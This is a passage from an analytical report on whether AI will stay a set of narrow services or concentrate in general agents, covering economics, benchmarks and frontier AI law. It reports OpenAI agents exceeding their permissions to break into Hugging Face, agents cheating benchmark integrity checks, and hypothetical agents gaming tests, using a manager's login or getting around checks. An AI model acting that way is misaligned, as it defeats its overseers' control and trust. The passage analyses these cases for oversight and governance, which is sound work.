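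Chess made McCluskey less optimistic. For about a decade, people working with chess programs fitted Drexler's services picture fairly well, but then the programs improved so much that the people mostly added mistakes. McCluskey guessed that human-level services would arrive from months to a decade before general AI with broad goals, if the leading developers were reasonably responsible. He also suggested that if developers found they had to give their systems broad goals to compete, people should take this as a warning that the risk was high and that something was wrong with the services picture.

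### Why tools turn into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool calculates which action would best achieve a goal and shows the result to a person, whereas an agent also takes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will favour agents. People use Google Maps because they want to get somewhere, so a car that takes them there is worth more to them than directions. People also slow the work down. Suppose a person's checks take up a share *h* of the time a job needs, and AI makes the rest of the job *k* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by:

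$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/k}$$

Suppose a person spends six minutes of a one-hour job checking the work. AI that does the rest 100 times faster makes the whole job only about nine times faster, and no AI can make it more than ten times faster while the person still does the checking. Checking now takes up 92% of the job's time, so better AI increases the reward for removing the person.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and which other software to use. For example, in an experiment comparing several treatments, assigning more subjects to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate can be at least 50% more efficient than dividing them evenly. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data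 to learn when acting doesn't help.

That proof is about the best possible agent, but companies have to decide whether to trust the agents they can buy. An agent could handle refunds more accurately than a bank's staff and still cost the bank more if its rare mistakes were very large. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. This fits the behavior of British financial firms that had deployed agents by 2026 but rarely let them act largely on their own.

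Branwen's argument is also better at explaining why systems become agents than why they become general. In one of the essay's examples, YouTube moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its choices. The recommender became more like an agent but still only recommended videos. The commercial reason for generality is that a developer can sell the same agent for thousands of kinds of work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about extinction risk from AI, argues that leading developers are trying to make their models more agentic because users want it.

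### The gain from the next investment

The total value that narrow models provide does not measure the incentive to build agents, because companies keep most of that value whatever they build next.

Suppose a bank would lose $100 million a year to card fraud without its fraud scorer, and the scorer prevents $90 million of that. A perfect replacement could save only another $10 million. The bank also spends $50 million a year on staff who investigate disputes, and an agent that did half their work would save $25 million before its own costs. The scorer is worth far more to the bank than the agent would be. But the bank has more to gain from buying the agent than from improving the scorer, partly because the scorer has left so little fraud to prevent.

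Narrow models could still compete with agents for money, chips and engineers. If a company could afford only one project, and each dollar spent would return $2 from improving its ad ranker but $1.50 from building an agent, it should improve the ranker. But a company that can borrow cheaply can do both, and the return on the ranker will probably fall as the easy improvements run out.

### Arrow's replacement effect

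The economist Kenneth Arrow identified a better reason for an established company to hold back. In 1962 he compared a monopolist's incentive to innovate with that of a company in a competitive industry. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the research that followed, defines this incentive as the difference between the profit a company can earn if it invests in research and what it would earn if it didn't.

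Imagine an agent product that would earn $30 billion and cost $20 billion to develop. An entrant, with no existing product to protect, gains $10 billion by building it. An incumbent whose customers would switch to the agent also loses $15 billion from its existing product. In billions of dollars, the two companies gain:

$$\text{entrant: } 30-20=10 \qquad\qquad \text{incumbent: } 30-20-15=-5$$

If an agent would earn the incumbent $10 billion but take $15 billion from its existing product, the incumbent would be $5 billion worse off and should not build it. The economist Jean Tirole called this the replacement effect. It depends on how much existing income the agent would take, rather than on the size of the incumbent's business. A company that earned $200 billion from narrow models would gain the full $10 billion if the agent didn't reduce that income.

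The incumbent's calculation also changes if a rival may build an agent anyway. Let *q* be the chance that a rival will take the same $15 billion whatever the incumbent does. If the incumbent's own agent would still earn $30 billion, its expected gain from building is:

$$G=30-20-15(1-q)$$

This is positive whenever *q* is above one third, and at *q* = 1 the incumbent gains as much as the entrant. *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (Cozzi, 2007) makes a similar point with a formal model. If a company's own research has no effect on how soon its product becomes obsolete, the company has no reason to hold back research to protect that product.

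But a rival would probably take some of the agent's sales too. If competition reduced the incumbent's earnings from its agent to less than $20 billion, building one would lose money even if the old income was certain to disappear. Expecting a rival therefore weakens the replacement effect but doesn't guarantee that building an agent will be profitable.

In other models, incumbents have more reason to innovate than entrants do. Gilbert describes one in which a monopolist outspends its rivals to win a patent because winning lets it keep its monopoly. This model fits AI poorly, since no patent gives a company the exclusive right to build general agents. According to *Product Innovation Incentives*, Arrow's ranking can also reverse when the innovation is a new product rather than a cheaper way of making an old one. One reason Gilbert gives is that a monopolist can sell both the old product and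 the new one, each to the customers willing to pay for it. For example, a search company could show adverts to people who use its free service and sell an agent to subscribers.

The replacement effect matters for frontier risk only if it applies to companies that could build frontier agents, which rules out most banks and retailers. OpenAI and Anthropic could build them, but they didn't start out with an advertising business to protect. The effect is most relevant to Alphabet and Meta, which have both an advertising business and the ability to build frontier agents.

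### Whether agents take income from narrow models

Advertising is a likely place for agents to displace income from narrow models. Alphabet and Meta use such models to choose and rank adverts, and earn money when people see or click on the adverts. A shopping agent that compares products on its user's behalf might never show the user an advert.

Google's search business had not suffered much from this by the third quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts revenue from search and related products at $63.35 billion, up 12% from a year earlier, even though the company's general AI app, Gemini, had reached a billion users. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks rose 8% and the price per click rose 4%, a combined increase of about 12%. YouTube's advertising revenue also rose 9%, according to *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps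 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026). Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said that investment in AI was increasing the number of searches.

There are possible signs of displacement. Clicks grew more slowly in the third quarter (8%) than over the first nine months of the year (11%). Google also showed 14% fewer adverts on partner sites. People may be visiting those sites less because AI answers their questions directly, but the totals alone aren't enough to establish that.

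Meta's advertising revenue rose 26% to $63.06 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta's Muse agent launched too late in the quarter to have much effect on that figure. Zuckerberg said shopping was Muse's most common use, with an average purchase above $200. Meta named commerce fees and subscriptions as possible sources of income from Muse but gave no revenue figure. If a $200 purchase through Muse cost Meta $4 in lost advertising, a 2% fee on the purchase would make up for it. In that case, agents could replace income from the ad ranker without leaving Meta worse off.

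Agents may even increase the income from other narrow models. When an agent pays by card, for instance, the bank still needs a fraud score. Suppose the agent product in the earlier example added $5 billion to the incumbent's existing income instead of removing $15 billion. The incumbent would then gain $15 billion by building it, more than the entrant would.

### Advertising profits and frontier spending

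Profits from narrow models can also strengthen the push toward general agents by paying for frontier development. Advertising provided nearly 98% of Meta's revenue in the third quarter. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital expenditure, which includes spending on data centres, rose to $34.9 billion from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Although its ad ranker is very profitable, Meta is evidently pursuing more general AI too. A week before the results, it released Muse Wonder, its first frontier model. The company's announcement (Meta, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg describing Muse and Muse Wonder as milestones towards "personal superintelligence for everyone".

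Meta's operating income fell 37%, mainly because of a legal settlement over young people's safety. Without that charge, it would have been $22.9 billion, slightly more than a year earlier. Hsiao (2026), in *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, concludes that advertising was still growing fast enough to fund the AI building programme.

Alphabet's figures are larger. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports capital expenditure of $51.4 billion, more than double the previous year's figure. Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, had operating income of $39.2 billion, and the cloud division had $11.1 billion. Advertising was therefore a major source of funding for this spending, but it didn't cover all of it.

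Only part of this is a transfer from narrow models to frontier ones. Google and Meta would sell some adverts even with much worse rankers. Their new data centres can also run ad rankers, and Alphabet's cloud division rents out computing power and sells the company's own AI chips. But both companies would have far less to spend on frontier AI without their advertising profits.

Meta and Alphabet are now spending more than their businesses bring in. Free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital expenditure, was negative by $2.1 billion at Meta and $9.1 billion at Alphabet. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new debt and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that Meta has committed $454.5 billion to future AI spending, while Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of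 commitments that stretch past 2031. The two companies would not have needed outside money if they were only investing spare advertising profits, so their willingness to raise it suggests that they expect high returns or fear falling behind their rivals.

Profitable narrow models can also give a company a reason to build general agents, because some uses of an agent earn more in a larger business. Gilbert finds modest support for the idea that large companies gain more from improvements to their own processes, because they apply each improvement to more output. If an agent's work raised advertising revenue by 1%, Meta would earn about $630 million more per quarter, while a company with a hundredth of Meta's advertising revenue would earn $6.3 million more.

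### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Anthropic, which earns its money from general models, is closer to Arrow's entrant. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Customers were willing to pay for general models even though narrow ones were cheap and widely available. The total doesn't separate agents from chat, so it is more direct evidence of demand for general AI than of demand for autonomy.

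The company's losses are harder to interpret. After an operating profit in the second quarter, it had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that came from an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that lenders can exchange for shares. That charge is almost no help in judging whether selling AI is profitable.

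Anthropic also had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Growth had slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Slower growth might make investors more cautious, but in the short run it could increase the pressure to build agents, because Anthropic needs to sell more valuable work to pay for the computers it has promised to use. The pressure would ease if Anthropic could cancel or resell much of that capacity, or if customers stopped paying extra for more capable models.

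### Agents that can finish paid projects

The Remote Labor Index is more direct evidence about what agents can earn. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

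An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs $80. If the agent fails, the client hires the professional anyway. With a success rate of *p*, the expected cost in dollars is:

$$20+80+600(1-p)$$

At a 2.5% success rate, trying the agent first costs $685 on average, so the client is better off hiring the professional directly. At 41.3%, trying the agent first costs about $452, roughly a quarter less than hiring the professional directly. The agent becomes worthwhile at a success rate of about 17%, and even the models that scored 21% exceed that. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% could create a new market, and profits from fraud scorers would not prevent it.

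The result is sensitive to the cost of checking. If checking cost $250 instead of $80, the client would be better off without the agent even at 41.3%. Agents would also be less attractive if clients couldn't recognise bad work, or if one failure could cause losses much larger than the price of the project.

These projects are also limited in scope and have a clear end. High scores give companies a reason to build agents that can complete long and varied work, but they don't show that companies need to give agents the broad, long-term goals that McCluskey proposed as a warning sign, so Drexler could still be right on that narrower question.

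### The fall in AI shares

Investors were less enthusiastic by the end of the year. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record (The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

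A fall in share prices makes agents more expensive to develop, because a company has to sell a larger stake in itself to raise the same amount of money. If the agent product in Arrow's example cost $25 billion instead of $20 billion, the entrant would gain only $5 billion. The incumbent would find building worthwhile only if it believed a rival had more than a two-thirds chance of taking its old income, up from one third. A long slump could therefore slow development considerably, particularly if lenders also withdrew.

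A shortage of outside funding would not affect all developers equally. Anthropic relies heavily on investors to pay for its growth, while Meta and Alphabet could limit their spending to what their existing businesses bring in and still invest tens of billions of dollars a quarter. In a shortage, profits from ad rankers might be one of the main things keeping frontier development going.

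## General agents that build and run narrow models

Meta now uses general agents to improve the ad rankers that help pay for its frontier AI, so narrow models and general agents can become more common at the same time. An agent can call existing specialised models, which is known as orchestration, or build and maintain new ones.

Agents that build narrow models could make such models much more common. In the earlier fraud example, a specialised scorer cost $100,000 to build, while a general model cost $1,000 to set up but 0.99 cents more per payment, so the general model was cheaper below 10 million payments. If an agent could build the scorer for $5,000, the difference in setup cost would fall to $4,000 and the break-even point to about 400,000 payments. Improvements in general AI would then give many shops that couldn't previously justify their own narrow model a reason to get one.

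### An agent that calls specialists

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of orchestration, connected ChatGPT to the specialised models on Hugging Face. ChatGPT could only handle text at the time, so it needed other models for pictures and sound.

One request was for a new picture in the same pose as a person in an example photo, and a spoken description. ChatGPT divided this into six tasks, such as detecting the pose, generating the picture and producing the speech, and noted which depended on the results of others. For each task, it used written descriptions of models to choose one from a shortlist of the most downloaded models of the right type. The software ran the chosen models and passed the detected pose to the picture generator. ChatGPT then combined the results into an answer. Drexler had proposed matching tasks to services by comparing vectors,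 but here written descriptions were enough. Anyone could add a specialist model by describing it.

Human judges tried 130 requests. The system resolved 63% of them with GPT-3.5 as coordinator, but only 16% with Vicuna and 7% with Alpaca, two weaker language models. The judges considered 78% of GPT-3.5's plans and 84% of its model choices reasonable. Multiplying those rates gives 66%, close to the overall success rate, which suggests that most failures came from the coordinator rather than the specialist models.

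The success rates are long out of date, and general models can now do several of the specialist models' tasks themselves. But the comparison between coordinators still shows that a large library of specialist models was of little use without a capable general model to direct it.

### Small models for routine calls

The specialists can also be small language models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper by Nvidia researchers, argues that most of what agents use language models for is repetitive, such as filling in a form or writing a command in a fixed format. The paper puts the cost of running a model with 7 billion parameters at a tenth to a thirtieth of that for a model with 70 to 175 billion.

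The paper also describes how to switch from a large model to small ones. A company records its agent's calls to the large model, removes private information and groups similar calls together. It then trains a small model on each group to take over those calls. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to train each small model.

The researchers estimated that small models could handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, an agent system that imitates a software company, and 40% and 70% in two other agents. These estimates are judgements based on what the calls involve, and the paper doesn't report a test in which small models replaced the larger ones. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells chips and software for running AI, and the paper recommends several of its products. It's less clear whether Nvidia benefits from small models in particular, because they might reduce demand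 for the largest data centres.

If all of an agent's calls cost the same and 60% of them move to a model that costs a twentieth as much, the total cost falls to 43% of what it was (0.4 + 0.6/20). That saving is a good reason to switch, although the paper acknowledges that a large shared model may be easier to keep busy, which lowers its cost per call. In MetaGPT, the researchers would still use the large model for some calls, including adaptive planning and debugging. Small models could therefore take over most of the calls while a general model still made most of the important decisions.

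### One forecasting model from start to finish

Suppose a supermarket chain with 200 stores and 5,000 products asks an agent to predict each night how much of each product every store will sell the next day. That requires a million forecasts. A general model would cost $10,000 a night at 1 cent per forecast, while a narrow model would cost $100 at 0.01 cents per forecast. The agent would therefore do better to build a narrow model than to make the forecasts itself.

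The agent starts by cleaning the sales records. If a store sold no bread on Tuesday, perhaps nobody wanted any, the store was closed, or the shelf was already empty when the store opened. The agent checks the stock records. If the shelf was empty, demand is unknown, so the agent marks the figure as missing instead of zero. It also adds holidays and planned promotions to the data.

Next it divides the records by date. It might train on sales up to June, use July and August to choose between versions, and save September for a final test. A random split would let the model learn from Thursday's sales when predicting Wednesday's, which it couldn't do in a real store.

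The agent then trains several versions, perhaps with gradient boosting, and compares their errors. For actual sales *y* and forecasts *ŷ*, a common measure is:

$$\text{error}=\frac{\sum|y-\hat{y}|}{\sum y}$$

If a store sells 100, 120 and 80 loaves on three days and the forecasts were 90, 125 and 85, the misses add up to 20 loaves out of 300 sold, an error of about 7%. The agent should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as repeating last week's sales, because a complicated model that can't beat the rule isn't worth running. It should also check that every input will be available when the forecast is made. A version that used the next day's actual weather would do well in the test but fail in the stores, which would have only a weather forecast.

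*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, describes how a retail forecasting agent can deploy a new model to ten stores first, with an automatic return to the old version if accuracy falls. Once the model is running in every store, the agent watches for changes in shopping habits and retrains it when necessary. Retraining needs care because a low forecast can cause a store to order too little and run out, and the resulting low sales seem to confirm the forecast. If the agent retrained on those figures without correcting them, the next forecast would be lower still.

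*Flowr* (2026) describes a supermarket system in which forecasts for each product and store go straight to other agents that monitor stock and handle orders. It shows how a forecaster can fit into a larger automated system, but it isn't an example of an agent building a cheaper replacement, because a fine-tuned language model makes the forecasts.

When the agent finishes the job, the chain has one more narrow production model. If the agent built a separate model for each of 40 product groups, a survey of models would count 40 more and might miss the agent.

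### How well agents build models

The standard test of this work is MLE-bench, which OpenAI built from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate model. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), engineers chose the 75 from 586 candidates. They expected an experienced engineer to need under two hours for 22 and more than ten hours for 15. An agent usually has 24 hours, and it wins a medal if its predictions would have placed high enough among the human competitors.

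*ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei, reports medals in 70% of the competitions. In *Praxist*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) report 80% for their company's own system, which runs on a DeepSeek model, and 73% for Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. The Praxist system cost about $41 per competition, and Claude Code cost about $512.

The ranking of the two systems is less certain than the percentages suggest. Each system went through the competitions only once, and Li and colleagues reported Praxist's highest-scoring official attempt that passed their integrity checks, which probably inflates its results. Among competitions where both systems had a score, Claude Code did better in 36 and Praxist in 33. But on either system's results, agents can now match human medallists on most of these problems for much less than an engineer would cost. Some of the competitions are more than ten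 years old, so the models may have read about winning solutions during training.

Medal rates can also mislead a buyer. In *MLE-World* (2026), one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% of attempts against 5.9%) but produced a valid solution only 78% of the time, against 96%. A supermarket that needs a forecast every night would probably prefer the more reliable agent.

Cheating is another problem. In nine of the 75 competitions, Li and colleagues threw out Praxist's best attempt and everything it was based on because it failed the integrity checks. A company that didn't check for cheating might deploy a model whose test score didn't reflect its real performance.

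MLE-bench also leaves out the beginning and end of the forecasting job. The competition organisers have already decided what to predict and how to score it, and nobody has to run the winning model afterwards.

### Agents that maintain ad rankers

Company reports cover more of the work, though in less detail. Meta (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to ad-ranking models, runs the training, fixes failures and plans the next round. Three engineers using it produced proposals for eight models, work that would once have taken sixteen people. Meta also says the agent "doubled average model accuracy" across six models but doesn't define that figure, which may well refer to the size of the improvements rather than accuracy itself.

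*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system at Meta. The company has dozens of different ranking models, and when a technique works on one, engineers rarely have time to try it on all the others. Meta's agent records which techniques worked on which models and tries them on others. On one experimental model, it cut prediction error by 2.56%. The paper concludes that such agents are especially useful for the long tail of models that experts neglect. If that is right, better general agents will help old narrow models stay in service, because engineers will no longer need to spend much time updating them.

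The agent also depended on specialised tools and instructions. With them, it correctly answered 68% of basic questions about one model and its training systems, while a general language model without them answered 8% correctly. So these results don't show that any chatbot would do similar work if given access to a company's models.

### Choosing the next experiment

Building a good model involves deciding what to try next, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. It uses eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The AI being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran every experiment. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours.

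Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure compares the computing time that each side needed to reach the same score:

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{expert's computing time}}{\text{model's computing time}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it could typically reach in about 17 hours what took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one) and results varied greatly between them. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

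The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores doubled only about every 14.6 months, so the recent acceleration is more in how fast models reach a good result than in how good the result is.

These tasks had a clear score, which a supermarket's problem may lack. The chain would have to decide, for example, how much wasted bread is as bad as an empty shelf. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, but it was in the expected direction. The strongest experts were also better at recognising when an improvement was just noise.

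Jaffe and Sherburn found no ideas new to the research literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, or in the experts' submissions. *AutoRSE* (2026) similarly finds that agents can improve recommender systems but rarely improve the core algorithms. This hardly limits the spread of narrow models, since a good demand forecaster needs no new ideas. It matters more for how far agents can speed up frontier research.

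A sales forecasting model and the agent that builds it pose very different risks. The model can only predict sales, but the skills the agent uses to build it, such as designing experiments and fixing failed training runs, also help to develop the next frontier model.

### Why the number of narrow models settles so little

People who hold the concentration view can now expect as many narrow models as people who believe the services picture. In the services picture, the narrow models are the services, while in the concentration view, general agents will build them and use them as tools. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, so even an accurate count of narrow models would barely favour either view.

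Growth in the number of narrow models is no more informative. If the number in supermarkets rose tenfold, it could be either because bounded systems were working well or because general agents had become good enough to build models cheaply. It would be more useful to know who sets the system's goals, who holds its permissions and who can alter its parts.

For YouTube's recommender, the answers are mixed. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google agents that write and test changes to the model that ranks videos. One agent can rewrite the reward, which defines success for the ranking model during training. Another decides which versions to test with live users. People still choose the overall business measures and limit how far some of them may move. The ranking model remains narrow, but a general model now helps decide what it optimises.

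*AutoLR* (2026) describes a more restrictive arrangement. An agent researches, programs and tests changes to a recommender, but engineers decide which changes reach users. An inventory that recorded only the kind of model in use would list both recommenders the same way.

Formal approval can also be misleading. If a manager approves all of an agent's 1,000 proposals, either the proposals are excellent or the manager isn't reading them. The company could find out which by including 20 faulty proposals and seeing how many the manager rejects.

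### Two readings of the same system

Suppose the supermarket's agent now runs the whole supply chain. It has built 300 forecasting models, which it calls every night before ordering stock.

Drexler could see this as a set of bounded services, organised much like the institutions in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. The supermarket's agent would have a fixed budget and no access to anything outside the supply chain. Separate software would check its orders, and managers would set the supermarket's goals. The agent's job would be limited even if it understood the business better than any of the managers.

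Ngo's argument about overseers suggests instead that the system is still one agent using 300 models as equipment, not 300 separate services. The agent decides when to replace each model, and it keeps track of why it built them and of a plan that may last for years. If limits on the agent made the chain less competitive, as Ngo's dilemma implies, managers would also be tempted to remove those limits.

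HuggingGPT gives some support to both Ngo and Drexler. Its success depended heavily on the coordinator, as Ngo would expect. But the coordinator's job ended with each request, which is a limit Drexler would want.

One could tell which reading fits the supermarket better by watching what the agent does when exceeding its limits would improve its results. For example, its forecasts might look more accurate if it dropped difficult products from the test, or it might save money by using a manager's login to change a supplier's contract. If the agent asks for permission, or if separate checks reliably stop it, Drexler's description fits. If it alters the checks, gets around them or continues with a plan that managers have cancelled, Ngo's does. The chain would have to repeat these observations whenever it installed a more capable agent, since the old one may have kept to its limits only because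 it couldn't find a way past them.

OpenAI's agents failed a test of this kind in July 2026, when they exceeded their permissions and broke into Hugging Face in order to do a bounded task. The incident doesn't show that they had a long-term plan of their own, so it isn't the worst case on Ngo's reading. But it is good evidence that giving a capable agent a bounded task isn't enough to keep it within its permissions.

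## Laws and proposals that separate narrow systems from frontier models

Legislators have to define which systems their rules cover if they want to prevent break-ins like the one at Hugging Face without adding paperwork for every bank that runs a fraud scorer. The European Union, California and New York have each written such a definition into law. Some campaigners want to go further and halt work on the most advanced general systems while keeping the specialised ones.

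### The EU's two tracks

The EU's 2024 AI Act bases one set of duties on what a system is for and another on how capable a general-purpose model is.

On the first track, a system is high-risk if it serves a safety function in certain regulated products or if its purpose falls within a listed area, such as recruitment, access to education or credit scoring. Its provider must manage risks, check the training data, keep records and allow for human oversight. Most systems on this track are probably narrow, but a general model that a company sells for ranking job applicants would also count.

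Many narrow models in production fall under neither the EU AI Act's high-risk rules nor its rules for general-purpose models. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts software that detects financial fraud, so a bank's fraud scorer isn't high-risk. Demand forecasters and most ad rankers are also outside the listed high-risk areas, although software that targets job adverts is included.

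The second track is for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

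Providers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

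The Act is least clear about internal deployment. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. But it also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from development. A company that uses an unreleased model only for its own research could argue that the exemption applies, even though some of the most capable models are used this way.

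### Later deadlines and older systems

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

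The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect in August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. For at least 16 months, the EU will therefore have the power to enforce its rules for frontier models while most duties for high-risk systems are on hold.

The Act also treats old systems more leniently than new ones. A high-risk system put into service before the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installs a narrow model in November 2027 to rank job applicants could keep it for years without complying, but would have to comply if it switched to a new system in 2028. Some narrow models may last in Europe because replacing them would end an exemption, which makes their survival even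 weaker evidence about which technology is better.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for generality and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies.

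New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version uses California's definition of a covered model. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of the Californian law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeat violations.

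| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| In force | Commission's powers since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
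| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both states require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They define a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a frontier model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

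California also protects employees who report dangers. New York requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay the costs of the office that supervises them.

The state laws deal with internal deployment more directly than EU law does. Large developers must send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But in most cases they must report an incident only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The laws might therefore not have required a report of the break-in at Hugging Face, although it was the kind of early warning that regulators would want.

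Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Congress may replace all three state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but would let the federal government block a model.

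### Why legislators aim at the frontier

A law aimed at frontier developers affects very few companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. Their *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) compares this with HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in early 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. They argue that a business might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advert. By contrast, New York's law doesn't count a company as a frontier developer if it only uses other developers' models or builds applications on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*,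 2026).

In the earlier invented example, 100,000 narrow models cause expected losses of $100 million a year, and one general system causes $100 billion. If a yearly safety review cost $10,000 per narrow model, reviewing them all would cost $1 billion, ten times the losses it could prevent. Spending the same $1 billion on the general system would be worthwhile if it cut that system's risk by more than 1%.

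This argument is about catastrophe, so narrow models may still need rules to prevent other harms. The software that underrated Black patients' needs did serious harm, though it was far below any compute threshold. In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Center for a New American Security held workshops on regulating frontier AI. Toner and Fist, who summarised them, warned that laws aimed only at the frontier would neglect harms such as discrimination, which come mostly from less advanced systems. That is a good reason for the EU to have two tracks, though it doesn't settle how heavy the duties on the first track should be.

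### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

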